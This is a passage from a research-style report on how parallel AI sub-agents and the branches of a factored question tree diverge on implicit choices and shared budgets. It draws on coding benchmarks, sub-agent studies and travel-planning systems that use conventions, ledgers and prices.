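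Agreement of 58% between two copies would be too low to keep the branches of a large question tree consistent. On a question with two options, it would mean that copies chose the more popular one 70% of the time, and five copies would all agree only 17% of the time. The 58% is an average across models, and agreement ranges from 27% for a small DeepSeek model to 92% for Google's Gemma 3.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 20 models, using questions from earlier studies of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When simply picking an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When trying to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to favour options in the middle of a range. Models from the same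 family agreed more than mixed groups.

Giving a model more time to reason did not improve coordination, and sometimes made it worse. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so two copies following the same rule could give different answers. Ballestero and colleagues also found exceptions to the benefit of trying to match. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89% of the time when picking freely and 79% when trying to match. Newer models have since overtaken the ones both groups tested, and the percentages may have changed. But the results give little reason to expect better reasoning alone to make isolated branches converge.

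### How a branch's own material changes its default

Every copy in these experiments answered the same question, but branches of a question tree answer different ones, which removes much of the advantage of using copies. Ballestero and colleagues prove that two copies of a model always agree if the model involves no randomness and both receive the same message. The buses branch and the charging branch never receive the same message, because the question is divided in order to give them different ones.

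If two branches have different defaults, the chance that they agree is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ, where the p's are one branch's probabilities and the q's are the other's. Suppose the buses branch picks 12 buses 90% of the time and 14 otherwise, while the charging branch, which has been reading about breakdowns and maintenance, does the reverse. They agree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, compared with 82% when they had the same default. Each branch is as predictable as before, but its usual choice now depends on its subject. A buses branch that reads manufacturers' warranties may default to a 12-year bus life, and an emissions branch that reads environmental studies may default to 15.

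*PARSER* (2026), which deals with long documents that sub-agents read in separate pieces, shows how strong this pull can be. In one example, the question was about someone called Elene. One sub-agent's piece concerned Grand Duchess Elena Vladimirovna of Russia, so it assumed she was Elene and reported that her husband was Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark. This was a mistake, whereas 12 and 15 years are both defensible. But in each case, a branch sees material that makes one reading seem obvious and doesn't see the material that would suggest another.

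Differences in background can have a similar effect. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that they were answering for people of various ages, occupations and education levels, pairs of models became worse at matching each other. An orchestrator that tells one branch to think like an engineer and another to think like an accountant may therefore get unwanted differences in their assumptions as well as useful ones in their judgements.

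### When every branch makes the same wrong choice

Branches can also agree on a wrong assumption. Suppose the council wanted spare buses but forgot to say so. If every branch assumes 12 buses, the report is consistent, but it recommends an 11.5 million dollar plan that leaves the town short whenever a bus breaks down. Nothing in the report would lead the adviser to ask about spares. If the adviser saw that one branch had assumed 12 and another 14, they would ask.

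*PARSER* describes a case where disagreement was useful in this way. The question was about a French pilot linked to the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*. One sub-agent answered François Coli, another answered both Charles Nungesser and Coli, and a third, misled by a painting called *L'Oiseau bleu*, answered Jean Metzinger. The lead agent rejected Metzinger, sent out further questions about the other two, and settled on Nungesser. If the painting had misled all three sub-agents, their answers would have matched and the lead agent would have had less reason to keep checking.

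Using copies of one model makes this kind of false agreement more likely. Ballestero and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kim and colleagues, who found that when language models answer wrongly, their errors are highly correlated. Shared defaults thus reduce conflicts between branches, including some that would have exposed a mistake. They work well for the spelling of "per cent", where almost any consistent choice will do, but they are a poor way to settle the number of buses, because the council may have a preference that nobody has asked about.

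Letting the branches talk to each other would not fill the gap either. Heng proves that agents who only exchange messages cannot learn anything that their combined information does not already contain. The buses and charging branches could discover by talking that one had assumed 12 and the other 14, since each has half of that information. But the five branches could not find out from each other how many spares the council wants.

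### Why the conflict goes unnoticed

The adviser adds up the branches' totals without seeing the fleet sizes behind them, so the sum doesn't show that one branch calculated the cost of 14 chargers and another the cost of 12 buses. The same problem occurs in software. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of AI agents programming together, notes that two sets of changes can merge without any reported conflict and still rest on incompatible assumptions. The merging tool compares lines of text, so it can miss assumptions that the text doesn't state.

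Someone who had worked on both branches would probably catch the mismatch on hearing the figure 14, but a strict question tree has no such person. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has raised this as a general objection to factored cognition. He thinks of human understanding as many small routines running in parallel, most of them idle until something relevant triggers them. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because exceptions, such as file paths, trigger other routines.

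Byrnes compares this to a team meeting. You may sit silently through most of it, then speak up when a colleague suggests something you tried last week without success. In factored cognition, you present your report and leave before the suggestion comes up. A depot branch that had found room for only 12 buses would flag the conflict with a plan for 14, but it has already delivered its costs by the time the adviser reads the charging figure.

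The objection does not depend on Byrnes being right about the brain, since the depot branch's absence matters on any theory of human thought. It is less clear whether the objection is fatal. Someone writing a series of posts on factored cognition replied that the problem was real but need not be unsolvable. Byrnes agreed, and claimed to be only cautiously pessimistic. An adviser can call a branch back but has to know what to ask, whereas the colleague in the meeting needs only to overhear. The company Cognition has met the same difficulty in its newer systems, where a manager agent divides large jobs among child agents. According to ZenML, the company has not solved the problem of how a child agent can pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing.

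Letting branches communicate would not always prevent incompatible choices. The agents in *CooperBench* could message each other, but in one case an agent was told its partner's plan and still worked as if the partner's code would never exist.

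## How often do parallel branches conflict, and what does it cost?

Most measurements come from programming, because researchers can merge two pieces of code, run tests and count what fails. *CooperBench*, which researchers at Stanford and SAP Labs built to measure how well AI agents cooperate, contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library and each adds a different feature. In one task, one agent adds a data type for unique identifiers, the other adds one for digital fingerprints, and both have to edit the same file.

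The two requests never contradict each other, since human programmers wrote a single solution for every group of features that satisfies all of them. But the features were designed to overlap, and in 77.3% of the tasks even the programmers' separate solutions conflict. The features are small, at 52 changed lines on average, so most of the difficulty should lie in fitting them together.

Each agent works in its own copy of the code and sees only the description of its own feature, but it can message its partner at any time. A program then merges their changes. If the changes clash, the program tries keeping both versions, and if that fails, a small AI model resolves trivial differences such as indentation. The task succeeds only if the merged library passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

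| Model | One agent adds both features (% success) | Two agents add one each (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6 | 5 |

Across all five models, single agents succeeded 32% of the time and pairs 17%. The loss was greatest on tasks of medium difficulty. The agents may have had effort to spare for coordination on very easy tasks, and even a single agent usually failed on very hard ones.

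In the version of *CooperBench* presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, pairs of agents using the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. This is evidence that the failures weren't just due to the programming being too hard. Pairs of human programmers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten, so the work can be divided, but the agents were bad at working that way.

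### What the agents' messages fixed

The researchers repeated the experiment without messages. When they used only the standard merging program, GPT-5's pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But after the extra steps for resolving clashes, the figure was 27.9% either way. The average over all five models was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without. The agents had mostly used messages to avoid editing the same lines, and software could often resolve those clashes anyway. Some models spent up to a fifth of their actions on messaging.

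Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) distinguishes agreeing on where to edit from agreeing on what the edits should do. Similarly, the buses and charging branches of the bus report could agree on who writes which chapter, but one could describe a fleet of 12 buses and the other a fleet of 14.

The experiment's instructions may have encouraged this. They called for preventing merge conflicts and exchanging exact line numbers, but not for comparing assumptions. The researchers had tried several versions of the instructions, and rewording brought only small improvements. Still, the result is stronger evidence against messages about who edits which lines than against messages in general.

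The researchers had GPT-5 classify the failed runs, and human experts agreed with it on 48 of the 50 they checked. The most common symptom, at 33.2%, was that both agents did the same work. The pair adding data types failed this way. One agent warned its partner not to add the identifier type, but the partner added its own version anyway. The merged library kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

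Another 29.7% of the symptoms were "divergent architecture", meaning the agents made incompatible design decisions. In one run, an agent rewrote a class while its partner added functions in the same region of the file. The merging program reported no conflict, but the partner's functions were missing from the result. Most of the remaining symptoms were problems with the agents' messages, such as repeated status updates (14.7%) and unanswered questions (8.7%).

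These percentages are shares of the symptoms, so 29.7% is not the chance that two agents will make incompatible choices. A failure counted as a coordination problem only if the agents' conversation contained evidence of one. A failure with evidence only in the code normally counted as one agent's programming error. This probably undercounts implicit choices, since agents are unlikely to mention choices they don't realize they made.

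### More agents and newer models

In a small experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had an independent chance of spoiling the result, the two-agent rate would imply 57% success with three agents and 47% with four. If each pair of agents had an independent chance of conflicting, it would imply 32% and 10%, because three agents form three pairs and four agents form six. The observed rates lie between these predictions, so conflicts seem to increase faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of pairs.

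The experiment is too small to establish the pattern. It also didn't test a single agent on three or four features, so part of the fall may come from having more work that had to succeed. The decline was smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents that plan physical tasks. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Coordination was better when a single planner had information from every agent than when each agent planned for itself.

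Later results suggest that better organization can remove the loss from dividing work between agents, though a stronger model alone does not. *Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organizing agents, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of CooperBench's pairs of features. A single agent solved 26 pairs and two agents in the standard arrangement solved 13, so dividing the work still halved the success rate. Two agents in Relic's arrangement, which has no fixed leader, solved 28.

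This is a small test by the system's own developers, but it holds the model constant, which makes it hard to attribute the usual loss to the model's programming ability. On a larger set of 469 pairs, Relic reached 79.1%, compared with 59.1% for the best previously released arrangement of equal partners and 74.4% for the best with a leader. Success rates on CooperBench have therefore risen far above the original 28%, so the first study's figures do not show a limit on what pairs of agents can do.

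### When an orchestrator decides what to divide

The agents in CooperBench could not choose whether to split the work, a decision that commercial systems usually leave to an orchestrator. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial systems: Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code. Each system attempted 354 programming tasks twice, once with sub-agents available and once without, using the same model, instructions and time limit both times. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800 at standard prices.

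A hundred of the tasks were short repairs to existing software. The other 254 were longer jobs, such as rebuilding a library in another programming language, recreating a program from its documentation, or making a long series of dependent changes. The totals below cover all the tasks, with computation measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
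|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without sub-agents | 146 (41.2%) | 164 (46.3%) | 155 (43.8%) |
| Tasks solved with sub-agents available | 154 (43.5%) | 122 (34.5%) | 136 (38.4%) |
| Tokens used, compared with no sub-agents | 3.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |

The declines for Claude Code and Kimi Code were too large to put down to chance, but Codex's small gain could have been chance. Codex also used more tokens with sub-agents, at 24.1 million for each task it solved, compared with 7.7 million without them.

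Sub-agents did the most harm on the short repairs. Claude Code solved 83 of the 100 alone but 59 with sub-agents, and Kimi Code's score fell from 77 to 59. Codex solved 71 either way. But on the 28 largest jobs, Claude Code went from two solved to six and Codex from six to seven, while Kimi Code stayed at seven. Among the four groups of longer tasks, sub-agents lowered the average share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points in the group with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points in the group with the largest. Large jobs have more work that can be done separately, which may outweigh the difficulty of combining it. However, each system ran each task only once per mode, so a difference of a few tasks out of 28 is weak evidence.

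Working in parallel seldom saved time. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and test set. Of the 366 cases that a system solved both with and without sub-agents, it finished at least 20% sooner with them in only 46. In one successful run, Kimi Code rebuilt a tool that extracts text from web pages. Its main agent wrote the central algorithm itself and gave packaging and checks to eight sub-agents, which cut the time from 734 seconds to 468. In other successful runs, a sub-agent built an alternative version or found a mistake in the main agent's work.

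Li and colleagues then examined all 1,062 runs with sub-agents available, alongside the matching runs without them. They found 804 coordination failures, spread over 650 runs. The table lists some of the main kinds and the two most like an unshared assumption.

| What went wrong | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Agents changed the same or related files without coordinating | 213 | 26.5% |
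| The orchestrator started so much parallel work that little time or effort was left for the essential parts | 154 | 19.2% |
| Sub-agents had to stop before finishing | 128 | 15.9% |
| An agent changed temporary files or tools that another was using | 54 | 6.7% |
| A sub-agent failed and nobody took over its work | 42 | 5.2% |
| A sub-agent's instructions left out part of what the task required | 23 | 2.9% |
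| Agents built related parts without agreeing how they would connect | 5 | 0.6% |

Many of these failures concern totals, such as the time that all branches share. Overspending on parallel work and stopping sub-agents early together made up 35% of the instances. The losses therefore depend partly on the time limit. A longer limit might have let some of the unfinished branches deliver usable work, although the cost would have risen further.

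### Why the two studies count incompatible choices so differently

Divergent architecture made up 29.7% of the symptoms in CooperBench, but Li and colleagues attributed only 0.6% of their instances, five cases, to a missing contract, where agents had not agreed how their parts would connect. In one, a sub-agent returned file permissions as a number while another sub-agent's tests expected text. Such mismatches are the closest equivalent in their study to the bus report's fleets of 12 and 14.

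Part of the gap is probably real, because an orchestrator can make shared choices before it delegates. When Kimi Code rebuilt a program for processing biological sequences, the main agent first wrote the code that every command would use, then gave that code's interface to 20 sub-agents. The paired agents in CooperBench had no orchestrator, so they had to negotiate any common design they needed while they worked.

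An orchestrator can also keep closely connected parts together. In 24.3% of its runs, Codex created sub-agents but never had two active at once. CooperBench didn't give its agents that choice, and Stanford HAI notes that the team picked tasks because they could produce conflicts. CooperBench is therefore a good test of how agents handle overlap but a poor guide to how often it occurs in everyday work.

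The rest of the gap comes from what each study counts. CooperBench classified the rewrite that wiped out a partner agent's functions as divergent architecture. Li and colleagues had a separate category for agents that overwrite one another, and would probably have put the same event there. They also counted wasted time and effort, for which CooperBench had no category, and including it lowers every other category's share. A broader definition of incompatible assumptions narrows the gap only a little. Combining the five missing contracts with incomplete instructions, clashes of scope across files, and information lost in handoffs gives 34 instances, or 4.2%.

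Implicit choices seem to matter a great deal when equals work on overlapping material, and less when someone divides the work and decides how the parts fit together. Even under an orchestrator, clashes over shared files remain common. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 0.6% that implicit choices hardly matter, or from the 29.7% that they cause almost a third of all failures in divided work.

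### Conflicts in ordinary software projects

Conflicts also occur outside experiments. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project can accept or reject. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five AI programming tools submitted to 2,807 projects between December 2024 and July 2025. In 40.2% of the projects, at least two of these pull requests were open at the same time.

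The researchers took one such pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two sets of changes. Among the 716 pairs they could test, 19.8% conflicted when both changes came from the same tool, and 41.7% did when the changes came from different tools. This fits the finding by Ballestero and colleagues that copies of one model make the same choice more often than different models do. But the two groups came from different projects. Projects that use several tools may be busier or have more people working on the same code, so different defaults may not be the cause.

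About 42% of the conflicts involved whole files rather than two edits to the same passage. In 26.8% of conflicts, one change edited a file that the other deleted, and in 15.1%, both changes created the same new file with different contents. In the bus report, the equivalents would be one branch revising a cost table that another cuts, or two branches each writing an introduction.

With many branches, even a 20% conflict rate per pair makes a clean merge unlikely. Five branches form ten pairs, and if each pair had an independent 19.8% chance of conflicting, all five would merge cleanly only 11% of the time. That figure would be somewhat higher if conflicts clustered around the same few files.

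The pull requests were not branches of one planned task, and nobody had divided the work to avoid conflicts. Some may have been rival attempts at the same job. A planned question tree could therefore have fewer conflicts. But Xu and colleagues counted only conflicts that the merging program could find in the text, so their figures leave out contradictory assumptions and changes that merge cleanly but fail to run.

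*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measured how often an agent's pull request conflicts with the main version of the project, which may have changed since the agent started. It found conflicts in 27.67% of the 107,026 pull requests tested. That rate overstates the problem for agents' work as a whole, because the sample left out every pull request that a project had already accepted. The 29,609 known conflicts are about 3% of the full collection of 932,791 pull requests. The true rate is higher than that, since some accepted pull requests must have had conflicts that needed fixing first.

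Pull requests that changed about two lines conflicted 9.9% of the time, compared with nearly 30% for those that changed about 25 lines. A branch that does more work before merging has more chances to conflict with the others.

### Separating division from extra computation

Comparisons between one agent and several often give the group more computation, so the group may do better even if dividing the task did harm. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by limiting the total number of thinking tokens each system could use.

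The questions required several linked facts, such as a building's architect, then the architect's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. In the arrangement closest to a question tree, a planner divided the question into roughly independent subtasks, agents answered these in parallel with equal shares of the allowance, and another step combined their answers. The table shows average accuracy for four models on two question sets.

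| Total thinking allowance (tokens) | One agent (% correct) | Parallel subtasks (% correct) | Effect of dividing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 32.2 | +3.2 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 34.2 | −4.8 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 36.9 | −4.9 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.3 | −3.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 39.6 | −3.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 39.9 | −2.7 |

With 100 tokens, neither system had room for useful reasoning. With more tokens, dividing the question lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points, in line with the 3.8 points that Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured. Even with 10,000 tokens, parallel subtasks were less accurate than one agent with 1,000.

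Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that the separate agents pass on. If the agents produce M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. A summary can leave out information about the answer but can't add any. Anyone who works from the messages could therefore do at least as well with the original material, if they made perfect use of it.

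Real models do not make perfect use of what they see, and Tran and Kiela found that agents working in sequence started to do better than a single agent when 70% of the words in a question's context were replaced with random ones. The theorem also assumes that the agents learn nothing new while working. If the charging branch phones a supplier for a price, its message contains information that was not in the adviser's original material.

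The size of the loss may be specific to these questions, in which one fact leads to the next. They are hard to answer in parallel because an agent can't look up the architect's birthplace until someone has identified the architect. Dividing independent searches, such as those in Floyd's example, should cause a smaller loss. The results also don't show how much of the loss came from conflicting choices and how much from information missing from the messages.

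Still, the experiment helps to interpret the study of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, where two of the three systems solved fewer tasks with sub-agents even though the sub-agents had more computation. With equal computation, the sub-agents would probably have done worse.

### From programs to prose

A report has no test suite, so evidence about prose depends more on readers' judgements. An early example comes from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could check each step without reading the whole book.

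For about 5% of the books, the summary was as good as one by a person who had read the book. More often, the summaries contained much of the important information but read like a list of events rather than a connected account. The researchers also described an error in summarizing *Pride and Prejudice*, where someone asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the model was given too little of it and reported a marriage proposal.

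GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the 5% is only of historical interest. The errors are still instructive because they resemble two different problems in the bus report. The marriage proposal is a reasonable reading by a branch that had too little material, like the charging branch's decision to equip 14 buses. The list of events is a fault of the summary as a whole, not of any one sentence.

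The programming figures don't apply directly to reports. Prose tolerates many differences that would stop a program from running, such as two names for the same vehicle. But a failed test at least alerts someone to a problem in a program, while the bus report's total gives no sign of one.

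## Can shared choices and budgets be settled before the work is divided?

The adviser could have written "plan for 12 buses and 12 charging places" at the top of every branch's instructions. This would have prevented the mismatch between the buses and the chargers, with less work than finding it afterwards. Later repair is therefore worthwhile only for problems that could not have been settled with less work in advance. But the adviser could have added this instruction only after noticing that the fleet size was undecided.

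### Writing the conventions first

A convention block is a text, written before the branches start, that fixes names, formats, assumptions and interfaces for all of them. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one for programming and writing tasks. The paper identifies two kinds of extra work that parallel workers add and a single worker avoids. In re-exploration, each worker has to rediscover what the orchestrator already knows. Alignment means removing inconsistencies between the workers' outputs.

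SquidAgent starts each worker with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, including the user's request, the plan and the decisions made so far, so that workers repeat less exploration. Walden Yan's objection to parallel agents was that sharing this context would not be enough, because each agent keeps making choices that the others can't see. The convention block is meant to settle those choices beforehand. SquidAgent's instructions require the orchestrator to cover every decision that independent workers might make differently, choose one unambiguous option for each, and show its exact form with an example.

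For the bus report, a convention block might look like this:

- Plan for 12 buses, with one charging place per bus.
- Assume that a bus lasts 12 years and charges overnight at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- Give costs before tax, in the form "8.4 million dollars".
- Only the depot branch prices the power connection.
- Call the vehicles "electric buses".

Together, these five lines settle matters of agreement, prevent double counting and fix points of style.

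### When is it worth dividing the work?

Some subtasks are so closely connected that the conventions would take longer to write than parallel work would save. SquidAgent therefore estimates the costs before it divides anything. The orchestrator predicts how many tokens each subtask's output will need, and how many it will need to write the conventions. If the subtasks need τ₁, τ₂, …, τₙ tokens and the conventions need C, the system runs them in parallel only if

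(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / (max τᵢ + C) > 1.9

The numerator is the time one worker would take to do everything in turn. The denominator is the time a group would take working in parallel. The group has to settle the conventions first, and then the longest subtask determines when it finishes.

Suppose there are four subtasks of 5,000 tokens each, so one worker would write 20,000 tokens. If the conventions take 2,000 tokens, parallel work takes as long as writing 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 tokens. The ratio is 2.86, so the subtasks run in parallel. If the conventions take 6,000, the parallel figure rises to 11,000 and the ratio falls to 1.82, so the orchestrator does the subtasks itself, one after another. Parallel work still looks faster at 1.82, but the threshold is well above 1 because predictions for individual subtasks can be wrong by a factor of two to five.

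Lin and colleagues use tokens rather than time because models are bad at predicting how long their own work will take. Across 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time. A correlation of 1 would mean the model had ordered the subtasks exactly right.

In one test, the system wrote a mathematics textbook with six chapters and four appendices. The chapters needed few shared conventions and had a ratio of 5.09, so separate workers wrote them in parallel. The appendices had to cite exact theorem numbers from all the chapters. Their conventions would have taken an estimated 6,000 tokens, which lowered the ratio to 1.45, so the orchestrator wrote them one at a time. When Lin and colleagues lowered the threshold enough for the appendices to run in parallel, the system produced 34 to 41 words per second, compared with 45 to 51 when it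 wrote them one at a time.

The rule compares times, and it counts only the alignment work that the orchestrator expects. An adviser who had not noticed that the fleet size was undecided would predict a short convention block for the bus report. This oversight would make the ratio high, so the rule would favour dividing the work, but the same oversight would cause the division to fail.

### Faster, but is it more consistent?

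SquidAgent averaged 38.1 words per second on nine programming, writing and planning tasks, compared with 17.2 for Claude Code running the same model. Lin and colleagues then removed SquidAgent's three main components one at a time on four of the tasks.

| Version of SquidAgent | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Complete | 42.93 |
| No convention block | 32.63 |
| Workers do not inherit the orchestrator's conversation | 30.88 |
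| Every eligible group runs in parallel, whatever the ratio | 29.14 |

Without the convention block, the system relied on a final review to fix inconsistencies, and output per second fell by 24%. This suggests that settling conventions in advance took less time than fixing inconsistencies afterward.

Lin and colleagues measured only speed for the reduced versions, so the experiment does not show that the block made the work more consistent. To assess the quality of the complete system, they had Claude Opus 4.6 mark a checklist of 21 to 37 yes-or-no items per task. SquidAgent met 98.2% of the items and Claude Code 97.1%, so the extra speed did not noticeably lower quality. But without scores for the version without the block, it is impossible to say whether the final review caught everything the block would have prevented. The complete system also keeps the final review, which suggests that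 its designers did not expect the block to prevent every inconsistency.

### Fixed allotments and requests to leave room

A convention block can set the number of buses but not costs that nobody has worked out yet, so the adviser needs another way to keep the total within 12 million dollars.

The simplest way to settle a shared budget before dividing the work is to give each branch a fixed cap. This keeps the branches isolated but rules out some plans that the town could afford.

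The loss depends on how well the caps match the real costs. In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) plan trips by giving each day to a separate agent. They found that the days of departure and return typically use 40% to 50% of the budget, because of fares and lodging. On a seven-day trip, equal allotments would give those two days only 29% between them, so they would run out of money while the days in between had more than they needed.

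A looser method is to tell every branch the whole budget and ask it to leave room for the others. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides a trip into transport, accommodation, attractions and meals. The accommodation agent, for example, has to leave as much of the budget as possible for the other three and return at least two plans. A program checks each plan against the rules for its own part of the trip. Another agent then merges the plans, starting with transport and attractions, then adding accommodation and finally meals. It tries every combination of the plans and sends faulty ones back for revision, up to 10 times.

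Lu and colleagues' method, using the model Qwen2.5-32B, produced a plan that met every requirement for 58.9% of the TravelPlanner test trips. Asking the same model for a whole plan directly succeeded on 2.8% of trips, and asking for a whole plan and revising it after automatic checks succeeded on 36.7%. With the stronger DeepSeek-R1, their method reached 87.2%. It also did better than the other two methods on a set of Chinese trips, solving 87.1% of the easy ones and 52.5% of the hardest group.

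Removing the instruction to leave room lowered the result from 58.9% to 49.4%, with clear drops in meeting the budget and hotels' minimum stays, which both depend on more than one part of the trip. Merging only the first plan from each agent, instead of trying every combination, lowered it from 58.9% to 46.1%. Having several plans from each agent therefore helped at least as much as the instruction to leave room.

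Telling the agents to leave room was far from enough on its own. Without checking and revision, the success rate dropped to 20.0%. Part of that drop came from mistakes within a single branch, such as choosing the wrong kind of transport, so it overstates how much repair the shared budget needed.

Asking every branch to be frugal can result in worse choices than the budget allows, and these scores do not measure that. TravelPlanner tests whether a plan breaks a rule, so a trip that leaves half its budget unspent can pass. If the town's branches all followed the same advice, the council might get the cheapest bus and the slowest charger when it could have afforded better ones.

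### A shared ledger

Bui and colleagues instead keep a running record of what all the agents have spent. Their system, HiMAP-Travel, works as follows:

1. A coordinator chooses the cities and the route, and gives each day's agent a rough spending target.
2. The agents plan their days in parallel, without seeing one another's reasoning.
3. When an agent tries to commit to its choices, a program locks the ledger so that no other agent can change it at the same moment. The program checks whether the new total would exceed the budget and whether another agent has already chosen the same restaurant or attraction.
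4. If the choices pass, the program records them. Otherwise it refuses them and gives the reason, and the agent tries something else.
5. An agent that cannot complete its day reports the kind of problem and any shortfall. The system cancels the other agents' work and restores the ledger to its earlier state, and the coordinator changes the plan. It makes up to three attempts in all.

In the last step, which Bui and colleagues call bargaining, the coordinator changes the task. The agents do not bargain over money, since they share the same total budget throughout. In one case, eight people had $6,500 for a three-day trip and needed lodging that accepted children under 10. The agent for the second day could not complete its plan in Baltimore, so the coordinator moved the trip to Salisbury, a smaller city in the same state.

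In HiMAP-Travel, the lock makes one agent finish its check and entry before another agent can begin its check. This prevents the error in the hospital example, where two doctors each checked that the other was on duty and then both went off duty.

With the small model Qwen3-8B, HiMAP-Travel met every requirement on 52.65% of 1,000 test trips. With the same model, training and search tools, a single agent that planned the days in order did so on 43.98%. Although the single agent had a record of its earlier spending, it stayed within budget less often as its conversation grew. On five-day trips, it was within budget 98% of the time on the first day and 42% on the last, compared with 91% on the last day for HiMAP-Travel. Working in order is therefore not always a safer way to keep to a total, at least for a small model with a long record to read.

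On a separate set of 180 trips, HiMAP-Travel's success rate fell from 52.8% to 48.9% when only bargaining was removed, to 43.2% when only the ledger was removed, and to 39.8% when the coordinator was removed with the ledger kept. Without a coordinator, the agents that committed first could take money that others needed later. Early overspending left later days incomplete in 23.4% of cases, compared with 2.1% for the full system. Other plans underspent, with about a quarter leaving more than 500 dollars unused.

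The town could run into the same trouble. Suppose the depot branch finishes first and commits 2.6 million dollars to works that include a new roof. The charging branch then commits 1.2 million, which leaves 8.2 million. The ledger program has to reject 12 buses at 8.4 million, although the town could afford them if it postponed the roof. The total stays within the limit, but which purchases are approved depends on which branch finishes first.

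A ledger can block a purchase, but it doesn't help the agents find a better one. After three failed attempts, HiMAP-Travel returns the one that scored best, and going over budget still accounted for about a third of the failures that Bui and colleagues examined. The ledger covers only spending, repeated venues and the type of transport. The agents eventually reported a workable plan for 176 of the 180 trips, but only about half of the final plans met every requirement.

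### Comparing the travel planners

Behavior Forest, a planner by Yuan and colleagues, falls between fixed allotments and a ledger. When one branch makes a plan, the system updates how much the others may spend. If the combined plans still exceed the budget, the system records that combination as a failure, so that the branches do not propose it again, and requests new plans. Planning a trip took 122 seconds when the branches ran in parallel and 428 when they ran in turn, so running them in parallel saved time even with the coordination.

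The three travel planners all report results for the same 180 trips.

| System | How it handles the shared budget | Model | Success rate | Success rate without that mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Instruction to leave room | Qwen2.5-32B | 58.9% | 49.4% |
| Bui and colleagues | Ledger | Qwen3-8B | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Allotments that change as others spend | DeepSeek-V3 | 91.7% | 75.6% |

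The mechanisms can't be ranked by these success rates, because the models differ and only the systems of Bui and Yuan had to search for travel information. Lu and colleagues supplied that information to their system. When Yuan and colleagues did the same, Behavior Forest reached 94.4% with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 76.7% for Lu and colleagues' method with the same model. This comparison is fairer, but the two systems differ in much more than how they handle money.

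The last two columns are more informative. A few lines of instruction added 9.5 percentage points to one system, about as much as the ledger added to another. The ledger's gain includes the effect of preventing duplicate bookings. Behavior Forest's mechanism added 16 points, but some of that gain comes from repair, because it also sends plans back after checking them together. For a small question tree, it is therefore worth trying the instruction before building a ledger.

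### Putting a price on the budget

The adviser can also control a total by setting a price. For example, the adviser could require every purchase to bring a certain benefit per dollar. Each branch then proposes only purchases that meet this standard. If the combined cost exceeds the limit, the adviser raises the required benefit and asks again. If money is left over, the adviser lowers it.

More exactly, suppose branch *i* can choose an option *x* with benefit vᵢ(x) and cost cᵢ(x). It picks the option that makes

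vᵢ(x) − λcᵢ(x)

as large as possible, where λ is the price. Every branch uses the same λ, so none needs to know what the others have chosen. A branch learns much less about the rest of the plan from one number than from a ledger of other branches' purchases.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this method to divide computation between questions put to an AI model, weighing accuracy on each question against a penalty for each unit of computation spent on it. When the penalty is zero, every question gets the largest available allowance. As the penalty rises, the easiest questions move to smaller allowances first, because extra reasoning helps them least.

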